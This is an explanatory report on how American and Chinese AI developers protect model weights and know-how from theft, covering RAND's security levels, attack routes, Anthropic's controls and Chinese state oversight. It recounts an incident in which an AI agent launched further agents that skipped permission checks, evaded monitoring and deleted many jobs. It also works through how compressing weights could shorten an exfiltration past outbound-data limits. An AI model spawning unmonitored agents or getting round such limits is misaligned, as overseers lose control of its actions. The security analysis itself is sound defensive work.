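# Do American and Chinese AI Developers Bear Unequal Costs in Protecting Their Models from Theft?

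## What does protecting model weights involve, and what counts as a burden?

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A modern model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model performs well, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the International AI Safety Report. The final weights are stored in a set of files, which total terabytes for the largest models. Anyone who copies the files and has enough computing power can run the model.

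Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, work mostly in the United States and China, and foreign governments have reason to steal from them. Protecting models costs money, slows research and restricts staff. People disagree about whether these burdens are heavier for American developers than for Chinese ones. Some hold that they are, since many Chinese developers give their weights away and so have less to guard. Park, in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, makes a related complaint about government testing rather than theft: American companies that keep their weights private face 30-day federal reviews and compliance costs, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek releases its models without either. Others answer that Chinese developers bear different burdens, above all official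 limits on whether their researchers may travel abroad. The two camps are counting different things, so a fair comparison needs a common list of burdens, as well as some account of what there is to steal and who might steal it.

### What a thief gains

According to the American research organisation RAND (2024), training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the layout of the network), but RAND thinks an expert might infer it from the weights. The training figures are old, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report from December, puts the companies' investment in their models at billions of dollars.

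A developer whose weights are stolen loses more than money. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they monitor how customers use them. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working on the strongest form of weight protection, pointed out in a talk that anyone holding stolen weights can remove the safety training, and that the developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, ranks this above the loss of the intellectual property. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently.

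Besides weights, a thief may want a developer's know-how, which includes the training methods, code, data recipes and experience needed to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study from July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares the two. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but they provide only one model, which becomes outdated. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or nearly a threefold gain each year.

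Know-how is also much harder to guard than weights. Some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few lines of code or a conversation at a party. Weights are large files, so a defender can slow their theft by limiting how fast data may leave the building. A two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to pass through a connection capped at one megabyte a second, which gives the defender time to notice. But the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such caps. Some thought them incredibly useful and nearly free, while others thought them ineffective and a serious hindrance to legitimate work.

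All this applies to closed models, whose weights stay with the developer and its hosting partners while customers can only send requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. China has embraced open-weight release, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. This affects the comparison between the two countries' burdens, because a developer gains nothing by guarding weights that are already public. But publishing the weights does not by itself reveal the know-how behind them, and until release the weights are as secret as a closed model's.

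Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. It copies some of the stronger model's abilities without taking its weights. DeepSeek allegedly did this with data from ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025).

### How theft happens

RAND lists 38 methods of attack on weights. Most of them come down to four routes: the network, insiders, suppliers and physical access.

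Network intruders exploit a software flaw or trick an employee into revealing a password, then work their way towards the servers that hold the weights. Even an old, simple flaw can let them in. RAND cites the breach of the password manager LastPass, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. The incident did not involve model weights.

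An insider is an employee or contractor who could use legitimate access to help a thief, willingly or under pressure. A thief can bribe or extort an insider, and an intelligence service can have its own agent apply for a job. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. RAND's experts disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. The concern is even greater for know-how. Participants in the 2026 study ranked human sources as the top threat, including employees who accidentally reveal information at conferences.

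Developers rely on outside suppliers for chips, cloud services and free software libraries, and an attacker who corrupts one of these can use it to get into the developer's systems. Attackers can also gain physical access. The methods RAND describes range from a USB cable, sold for $180, that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, to armed break-ins and military takeover.

These routes are largely independent, which is a main reason protection is expensive. Excellent network security does not stop a bribed engineer, so a developer has to pay for defences on every route at once. RAND's analysis mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret, but it expects developers to have a significantly harder time where their own country's intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on home soil.

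### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced a scale for weight protection, from SL1 to SL5. Each level is defined by the attacker it should stop and includes all the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the description of each attacker's means.

| Level | Attacker that it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
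| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state attackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades |

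A state attacker here means an intelligence service or a group working for one, so the important step is from SL3 to SL4, where the opponent changes from a criminal or an employee to a government. RAND estimates that each of the top cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, whereas only a handful of targets ever attract SL5 operations. RAND's benchmark is two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

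The scale is based on interviews with about thirty experts and a review of past attacks, and nobody has tested it by attacking a developer at each level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by those states, and in 2024 it judged that no developer could yet build one.

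Even so, it remains the common standard of comparison. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) adopted its top level when they drafted detailed requirements in March, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended all five levels to know-how. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, calls it widely used and cites a *Financial Times* report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

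### The four parts of the burden

In this report, "security burden" means everything a developer loses to theft and everything it spends or gives up to protect against it. The burden has four parts, and only the first would appear in the developer's accounts as security.

Direct spending covers security staff, guarded and shielded buildings, special hardware, and outside teams who try to break in. The draft SL5 standard, which indicates the upper end, includes a network with no outside connections, entry chambers that admit one person at a time, and two encryption devices from different manufacturers on every link between sites. Much of this takes years to build. Neither American nor Chinese developers publish full security budgets, so outsiders can't compare the totals directly.

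Controls also slow research, which may well be a greater burden than the equipment. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be safe unless a developer limits access to the low tens of people; others called such a limit unnecessary or unworkable. Under the draft SL5 standard, only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature may run near the weights. Large transfers between protected sites must travel on physical disks, which might rule out training one model across several data centres. Thiergart singles out compartmentalisation, which lets each researcher see only part of the whole, and thinks that the extreme form usual in American government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. No measurement of the slowdown supports these informed guesses, and the experts in the 2026 study disagreed mainly about whether the protection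 justifies the burden.

Protection also involves limits on staff. For know-how at the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list strict rules on foreign travel, a duty to report personal relationships, checks on what employees publish, and remote work only from approved places. The fifth level adds government-style clearance and living quarters on site. These limits burden employees, and they burden the developer when people leave, decline to join or cannot be hired. Thiergart considers American clearance procedures too slow for an industry in which a very high proportion of technical staff are not US citizens. Such limits count as part of the burden whether a government or an employer imposes them.

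The last part is expected loss, which is the chance of a theft multiplied by the damage it would do to the developer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company faces a 5 per cent chance each year of a theft that would cost it $2 billion. Its expected loss is $100 million a year, and a measure that halves the chance is worth up to $50 million a year to it. Leaving this part out would badly distort the comparison, because low spending on security could mean that a developer faces few thieves, that it has little they want, or that it is running a large risk that has not yet led to a theft.

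### Who pays, and who is harmed

Governments bear some of the cost of protection, and a comparison of companies has to count that share separately. A state can vet employees, share intelligence about attackers or lend its own hackers to test a company's defences. Developers may need such help to reach SL5, the highest security level. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it. If one government supplies this help and the other leaves its companies to buy their own, two equally well-protected developers could pay very different amounts. A government can also add to a developer's costs overall, if meeting its demands costs more than its help saves.

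The harm from theft also needs to be separated by who bears it. When a thief takes a model, the developer loses sales and its lead over competitors. If the thief then uses the model to attack hospitals or power grids, the victims bear that loss, and if a rival state gains a military advantage, the loss falls on the developer's whole country. Bengio and colleagues observe of AI risks in general that developers bear only some of the potential cost. A company that considered only its own expected loss would therefore tend to buy less protection than its country might want. A government that requires SL4 or SL5 is asking the company to pay partly for other people's safety, and that extra cost is part of the company's burden even though most of the benefit goes to others.

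## What does protection demand of American developers, and how far have they got?

Anthropic admits that it cannot yet keep a determined foreign intelligence service away from its weights, and outside reviewers say the same of OpenAI. The burden on these companies therefore includes both what they spend on their present defences and what they would have to spend to reach SL4 or SL5. Anthropic has described its present defences in some detail, while most public information about OpenAI's and Meta's comes from newspaper reports. Estimates of the cost of going further rest largely on expert judgement.

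### What the higher levels require

The higher levels of RAND's scale require a developer to isolate its systems, keep few copies of the weights, give few people access to them, control its suppliers and vet its staff. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, recommended similar measures to the *Financial Times*. She called for isolation from outside networks, stronger controls on suppliers and tighter limits on employees' access, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which adds that such measures could slow the development of new models.

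Isolation is probably the hardest of these. An isolated ("air-gapped") network has no connection to the internet, so a hacker abroad cannot reach it without an insider, a corrupted component or someone in the building. But researchers working on it cannot download a software library or use an AI model that runs elsewhere, and someone has to inspect whatever they want to bring in. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals, that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thinks powerful AI may arrive.

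By October Anthropic had built prototypes of its main research workflows under what it calls extreme security practices. Staff ran workloads in them to find out how much the practices would reduce productivity, and examined which systems would take longest to convert. They did not focus on the physical protections such a network would also need. Anthropic does not say how much productivity fell, though that would be the most useful figure for judging the burden of SL5.

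Running a finished model in isolation is easier than doing research in isolation. A customer's request and the model's answer are short pieces of text, which can pass through a narrow channel that the developer inspects, while research involves constantly changing code and enormous files. Versions of Anthropic's Claude models for national security work already run in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the users of these models all hold at least a Secret clearance and work from accredited networks, and Anthropic does not currently monitor what they do with the models. The company also plans to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

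Keeping few copies of the weights conflicts with selling to many customers. Weights have to sit next to the chips that run them, and Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services as well as directly. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that supply its computing power. Defence is becoming harder partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is. A developer could turn down capacity from the weaker providers, but it would then serve fewer customers or train more slowly, and that loss would not appear in any security budget. Building its own data centres gives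 it more control but also more to guard. In October Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres, as its own construction sped up.

Strict limits on access, such as the low tens of people that some of RAND's experts wanted, could hinder safety research as well as product development. In February Anthropic estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time staff were studying the behaviour of its released models, in ways at least roughly aimed at finding serious faults. Much of that work requires only sending requests to the model, but some of it examines the model's internal calculations, which requires more access than a customer has.

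Any limit also has to cover AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's employees rely on them heavily for coding. An agent normally asks a person before it runs an unfamiliar command, but Anthropic concedes that this review is weak, because nearly all the commands are harmless, so people stop looking closely. Most users let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking.

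ai.rud.is recounts what happened when one employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster that held very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, all of them outside the company's automated monitoring. One deleted a large number of jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes this was an accident, but has no monitoring record to confirm it. The company has since added controls that would very likely prevent a repeat, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of such clusters. A thief who hijacked an agent with that much freedom would gain a good deal of access. Taking the freedom away would cost some of the speed for which developers use agents in the first place.

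Suppliers cause security problems even when they handle nothing as valuable as weights. In April 2026 contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to several models. One was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general release because of its hacking ability. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks, though not to the weights of any of the models. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. To hold suppliers to a higher standard, a developer has to inspect their products, check their staff and reject suppliers that fail, which means longer waits and fewer firms to choose from.

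### How close OpenAI and Anthropic are to SL4

The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Faisal, the report relied on two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify it independently. Rosen told the newspaper on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen considers this well below what a developer needs against a state as capable as China.

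Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating. Outside reviewers can miss weaknesses as well as defences that a company keeps secret, so the true level might be higher or lower than they think. The objection does much less to rebut the main finding, because Anthropic's own risk reports exclude state attackers from the threats that its defences should stop. It therefore remains unclear whether the company has reached SL3, but its published documents make it fairly clear that it has not reached SL4.

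There is less public evidence about OpenAI, but one event supports the reviewers. CBS News reported that Hacktron, a small security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026. Hacktron has far fewer resources than the hundred people and state infrastructure that RAND assumes for an SL4 attack, so its success suggests OpenAI would struggle against an intelligence service. The break-in is weaker evidence that the weights could be stolen, because an intruder would still have to find the servers that hold them, get permission to read them and move a huge amount of data out unnoticed.

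Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, sees a mismatch between what the companies say about the risks of AI and what they spend on cybersecurity. If she is right, American developers have so far avoided much of the burden of full protection but face a greater risk of theft. Nobody outside the companies can check this against their accounts.

The gap looked worse because the report came two days after the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption. According to ynet, American authorities did not consider the threat immediate or widespread. Even so, the companies now hold research results that a foreign state would strongly want, and defences that rely on the size of model weights do little to protect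 those results.

### What Anthropic says about its defences

Anthropic sorts the attacks on its weights into six groups: compromised staff devices, corrupted suppliers, physical attacks, intrusions into cloud systems, misuse of one account to gain greater powers, and removal of data. It lists ten controls against these attacks. The company does not say what the controls cost, so the last column below is inferred from how each control works.

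| Control | How it hinders a thief | Probable cost to ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data | Copying huge files takes longer and is easier to notice | Large transfers need special arrangements |
| Approval by a second employee | One stolen account or dishonest employee is not enough | Requests wait for a colleague |
| Approved software only | Malicious programs cannot run on staff devices | New tools wait for review |
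| Physical security keys | Fake login pages do not yield a usable login | Small |
| Approved devices only | A thief cannot log in from another computer | Small; staff cannot use their own machines |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | Nobody can save weights outside the protected area | Sharing models with partners takes more work |
| Hourly login for powerful cloud accounts | A stolen session soon expires | Frequent interruptions |
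| Separate network zones | An intruder in a weak system cannot easily move to a sensitive one | Connecting systems takes more engineering |
| Central monitoring | Unusual activity raises an alarm | Analysts have to investigate false alarms |
| Approved network locations only | Stolen logins fail elsewhere | Less freedom to work remotely |

Most of these measures are normal practice at a careful technology company, and several cost little. Requiring a second employee's approval and limiting outbound data are more specific to protecting model weights, and they interfere more with research.

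The limits on outbound data can hinder a thief far more than they hinder the developer's sales. Anthropic's February report does not state the actual limit, but suppose it is 1 gigabyte an hour and the weights fill 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes). Copying them out would take 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, compared with about 27 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second.

If monitoring had a 5 per cent chance of catching the transfer on any given day, a thief would complete an 83-day copy unnoticed about once in 70 attempts. But the thief could first shrink the files by storing each weight with a quarter as many bits, which often reduces a model's accuracy only slightly. The copy would then take about 21 days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would rise to roughly one in three. The protection from a limit on outbound data therefore depends on the monitoring behind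 it, and a thief who can use several exits at once weakens the limit further.

The same limit hardly affects a developer's system that only answers customers. A 750-word answer takes up about 5 kilobytes, so 1 gigabyte an hour allows around 200,000 of them. But a research team sending a newly trained model to another data centre would need 83 days, just as the thief would. The developer must either make an exception, which a thief might exploit, or move the model on disks. This may partly explain why RAND's experts disagree about such limits.

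Anthropic calls its present standard of protection ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. Despite the similar name, this is the company's own scale and not RAND's. It aims to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. Anthropic explicitly leaves three kinds of attacker out:

- state programmes that target the company specifically, for example with new methods of attack or by recruiting insiders;
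- about ten non-state groups that have the resources or backing of a state and can exploit software flaws still unknown to the software's makers;
- sophisticated insiders, which the company defines as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access.

The definition of sophisticated insiders is broad and seems to include many of the company's own researchers and engineers, and perhaps some staff at its cloud providers. RAND's SL3, by contrast, requires protection against insiders. That difference alone might explain a rating just below SL3, although the reviewers' reasoning is not public.

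Six months later, little had changed. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) again has an appendix on weight security, in which ai.rud.is finds the same ten controls, with Anthropic withholding caveats to six of them. Sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new methods remain out of scope. Anthropic describes its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 as not good enough, according to Faisal, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar, though it is investing heavily to meet it. Anthropic cannot inspect its rivals' defences and has an interest in saying they are no better, but its claim is consistent with what the December reviews found at OpenAI.

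The list of controls may hide improvements, since a company can strengthen a control without renaming it. But the models they protect became much more valuable during the same six months. In February, Anthropic's most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use. By August it had an internal model, known only as Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model it offered to outsiders. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) thinks the theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticises the company for still protecting its weights only to ASL-3.

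Anthropic expects protecting its models to become harder. According to ai.rud.is, it reasons that AI models are improving faster than defences are maturing, so motivated attackers are becoming too sophisticated for a company to stop reliably. Anthropic also thinks that its other safeguards make stealing the weights more attractive, because they make it more expensive to copy a model's abilities through ordinary use. These safeguards include stricter identity checks on customers and measures against distillation, such as having a small model paraphrase some of the text that its strongest model produces between steps. A closed developer that spends money to block distillation may therefore have to spend more on weight security too.

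### Guarding against insiders

In November, the *Financial Times* described staff rules at three companies, all of which consider insiders a major concern. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the newspaper's findings, which came from a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and what it calls "tented spaces". Its private and public meeting rooms are in separate areas with different entry rules. Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, has led its corporate security since August 2025, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the NSA.

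Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own employees. It told the newspaper that it vets staff strictly, controls their access and monitors them for signs of insider risk. In 2025 it also set up a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA. At Meta, the laboratory that works on the most advanced AI has its own building in Menlo Park, which other employees cannot enter. Even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

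The companies have reasons for this caution. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian whom prosecutors charged with stalking employees of Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Before listing its shares in November, Anthropic warned investors in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had already been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more. It added that rivals and state-backed groups might pressure its employees. Companies have to disclose serious risks in such filings and tend to list every risk they can think of, so the warning about pressure is weak evidence by itself. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened.

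These measures burden employees mainly at work. Staff need permission to enter rooms, and colleagues with a background in intelligence look for suspicious behaviour. Meta's closed building also keeps ideas from spreading to the rest of the company, a mild form of the compartmentalisation that Thiergart expects to be damaging in its extreme form. But none of the measures Constantin describes restricts employees' personal travel or amounts to government-style clearance. They are also much easier to introduce than a new kind of network, which may be why companies still around SL3 in other respects have already adopted them.

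Surveillance of staff is likely to increase. By 1 January 2027 Anthropic wants central records of all its critical AI development, and it plans to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Its existing monitoring of AI agents suggests how much work that involves. In February one model was checking at least a tenth of the code changes and commands that agents produced for more than 90 per cent of employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week, which other models filtered and summarised. A researcher read the summaries and around 20 full transcripts. The company said that neither the checks nor its employees had found any action that would contribute significantly to a serious incident. But an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March and found several new weaknesses, some of which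 Anthropic has fixed, according to ai.rud.is.

### What the protection costs

No developer has published a figure for the cost of reaching SL4 or SL5. RAND's descriptions of these levels give the attacker's budget, and a defender might have to spend far more or far less. The cost of developers' current defences is not public either.

The missing figure for lost productivity matters most, because a small slowdown can cost more than a large security department. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, including computing power. A security team of 400 people at $500,000 each would cost $200 million. If the team's rules make research 5 per cent less productive, the developer loses another $500 million worth of work. At 1 per cent, the loss would be $100 million, less than the cost of the team. Nobody outside the companies knows which case is closer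 to the truth. Anthropic's prototypes of isolated research may be the first serious attempt by a frontier developer to find out.

Security staff are scarce as well as expensive. In May Anthropic postponed those same prototypes from mid-May to the end of September to free staff to strengthen its defences generally. It reasoned that security depends on the weakest link, so many small repairs would do more good in the short run than an ambitious experiment. That was probably sensible, but it delayed work towards SL5 in favour of progress towards SL3.

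Anthropic is the clearest example of an American developer giving up time for security. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making sure that a model behaves as its developer intends). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller experiments continue during the delay.

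The six-week delay may have only a slight effect on AI progress. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not from measurement. It also excludes the cost to Anthropic, which may lose sales if its next product arrives six weeks late, even if AI as a whole advances almost as fast as before. Anthropic is also using the time for alignment, so only part of that cost is due to security.

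Other spending is just as hard to divide. Anthropic's August report lists weight security both in the appendix on theft and among the measures that could block harmful actions by the company's own models. The same limits on outbound data would hinder a foreign spy and a model that tried to copy itself out of the company. Anthropic would therefore have reason to pay for some of these controls even if no government wanted to steal from it.

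Anthropic may have to slow its research further to protect its models. It considers it plausible that as early as the start of 2027 its systems could automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers, in AI and in fields such as weapons development. It aims to complete a strong majority of its planned general security improvements by 1 July 2027. If both dates hold, its models will for several months be far more valuable to a foreign state than they are today, while its defences are still unfinished. Anthropic could shorten that period by moving more people to security or by delaying its models again, but either would slow its research.

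## What security help do the two governments give their developers?

American developers buy most of their own protection. Chinese agencies warn developers about spies, inspect their offices and control who may invest in them or buy them. Chinese law also requires companies to defend their systems, but leaves them to do and pay for most of the work. There is little public evidence that state staff defend the servers of companies such as DeepSeek or Alibaba, so the evidence only partly supports the common assumption that Chinese developers need not buy protection because the state guards their laboratories. The American government supplies warnings and tests, and so far it has asked for less in return.

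### What Chinese law requires

Two Chinese agencies matter most to AI developers. The Ministry of State Security runs spies abroad and looks for foreign spies in China. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, licenses AI services for the domestic market and regulates data leaving the country. It can also order a product off the market without going to court (Stan, 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*). Four laws set out most of a developer's duties to the state and the state's powers over it.

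| Law | The company's duties | The state's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law (2017) | Protect each system to the standard for its grade; keep network logs for at least six months | Inspect systems; demand technical help with security and criminal investigations |
| Data Security Law (2021) | Sort data by importance; assess the risks to important data and report them | Obtain data for the same kinds of investigation |
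| Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023) | Take precautions against spies and train staff in them | Examine a company's devices, files and data, with a senior security official's approval |
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Support the state's intelligence work | Ask companies and citizens to cooperate |

Under China's Cybersecurity Law, companies grade their systems from one to five by how much harm would result if they were damaged. They must register systems at grade two or above with the police, and a licensed assessor must test grade-three systems every year. The national standard behind the scheme describes grade three as protection against organised groups with fairly ample resources, and grade four as protection against hostile organisations with the resources of a state. These descriptions resemble RAND's SL3 and SL4. But an assessor mainly checks that a system has the listed measures,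 which is much easier than showing that it would withstand an intelligence service. The company pays for both the measures and the assessment.

The Counter-Espionage Law demands more of organisations that the Ministry of State Security designates as priorities. They have to close off sensitive sites, protect their networks to official standards and check on staff who have left secret work. RAND recommends similar measures at its higher security levels. The ministry does not publish its list, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba is on it. A developer on the list would get the ministry's guidance, but it would also have duties that American law imposes mainly on companies holding classified information.

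### Warnings and inspections in China

Much of the ministry's visible help is public advice. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that on 8 June 2026 the ministry warned developers about relay services, middlemen who sell access to foreign models such as Claude that are not officially available in mainland China. The ministry said some of these services stored users' data without adequate encryption and might leak or sell it, and it told developers to choose authorised platforms. Such advice costs the state almost nothing. It protects what developers type into other companies' models but does little to protect the models they build themselves.

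In September the minister, Chen Yixin, described six risks of AI in the regulator's journal, including espionage. According to a summary by JRJ (2026), a Chinese finance site, he said that foreign intelligence agencies use AI to gather data and trade secrets on a large scale, while careless Chinese users feed sensitive material into foreign AI products. Model weights would presumably count as trade secrets, but the summary does not mention them. In Cowhig's English translation (2026), Chen urges the country to "accelerate the establishment of a system" for controlling AI security risks, which suggests that the system was not yet complete.

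*China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chinese developers must also pass a government security review and register before they launch a public AI service. "Security" has a broad meaning here. The official technical requirements for these reviews deal mainly with illegal material in the training data and forbidden answers from the model, so a developer could pass with poorly guarded weights. The day after Chen's article, the regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which is non-binding guidance that concentrates on autonomous agents, robots and loss of control.

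The regulator can be far more intrusive when it suspects a leak. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of quietly passing their customers' requests to Claude and using the answers. The regulator then began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which relied on people familiar with the matter. Stan adds that the regulator had summoned all seven companies and had not decided on any penalty. Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency, relays that officials went to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot to question executives and staff about how serious the leak was. The government feared that Chinese military, police and business data had reached an American company.

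These inspectors were protecting data from the developers, who were themselves suspected of leaking it. The case is also a rough test of how closely the state watches its laboratories. By Anthropic's count, DeepSeek exchanged more than 12.1 million messages with Claude within 14 days in July. An agency monitoring DeepSeek's outgoing traffic would have had a good chance of noticing, but the investigation began only after an American company published a report.

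Chinese officials may instead have known about the copying and tolerated it until it became embarrassing. In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA judged it likely that the Chinese government knew. The late start of the investigation is therefore only modest evidence against close monitoring.

### How well Chinese developers protect themselves

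The best-known evidence dates from January 2025, when researchers at Wiz, an American security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys, and an intruder could have taken full control of it. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. Even an amateur could have found this flaw, so the database would have failed the lowest of RAND's levels. But DeepSeek had become famous only that month, and it has since had almost two years to improve.

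The newer evidence comes from Anthropic's accusations. According to Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying Bloomberg and Gizmodo reports, Anthropic found names, email addresses and company information from hundreds of users in the requests that reached Claude. If so, some Chinese developers were still careless with their customers' secrets in the summer of 2026. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it had reason to publicise the matter, but the Chinese regulator evidently took it seriously. A company may also guard its own secrets better than its customers'.

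Neither case involves stolen weights or a break-in by a foreign state. No Chinese developer has a public outside rating like the one that placed OpenAI and Anthropic near SL3, and none is known to have published an account of its defences as detailed as Anthropic's. Chinese developers could be well behind the Americans on security or could have quietly overtaken them. The open database makes it seem more likely that they were well behind in early 2025, but there is too little evidence to judge where they stand now.

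### Keeping owners and expertise in China

The state's interest in DeepSeek grew quickly after its success. By March 2025 the government of Zhejiang, the eastern province where DeepSeek's parent company is based, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person, according to two anonymous sources cited by The Information. The same article described limits on some employees' travel. The Decoder suggests the measures were meant to prevent leaks and unwanted acquisitions.

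Screening investors could stop some theft. Before buying a stake, an investor normally asks about a company's plans, costs and technology, so a foreign agency or a rival could learn a lot by posing as one. Officials with access to intelligence files may spot a false investor more easily than DeepSeek could, and the province seems to pay for the screening. But screening also lets officials turn away an honest investor whom DeepSeek would have liked to meet. The reports do not say how many investors Zhejiang rejected, or whether the screening continues.

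The central government went much further with Manus, a company that makes AI agents and had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. After Meta bought Manus for $2 billion, Beijing made Meta undo the purchase and took steps to limit American investment in companies with sensitive technology, according to Internetua's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The deal had increased officials' fears of losing important technology and talent.

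One of Manus's founders said in 2025 that its agent ran on Claude and on adapted versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. So Meta would have gained little in the way of model weights, and mostly know-how, a product and a team. The reversal made it no harder for a thief who wanted any of these to attack Manus's computers.

The reversal may have been expensive for the owners. Because they got the company back, their loss is the difference between Meta's $2 billion price and whatever else they could get for it. If the best remaining buyer would pay $1.5 billion, they lost $500 million. Future founders may lose money too, because investors pay less for a share in a company if its sale abroad might be blocked.

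China's new rules on outbound investment, which took effect on 1 July 2026, restrict sending technical staff abroad, arranging for people to work there, guiding foreign colleagues from within China and training them across borders, where these activities involve prohibited exports. Without such rules, a company barred from exporting a technology could send its engineers to a foreign subsidiary to rebuild it there. This account comes from the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, which quotes a translation of the rules.

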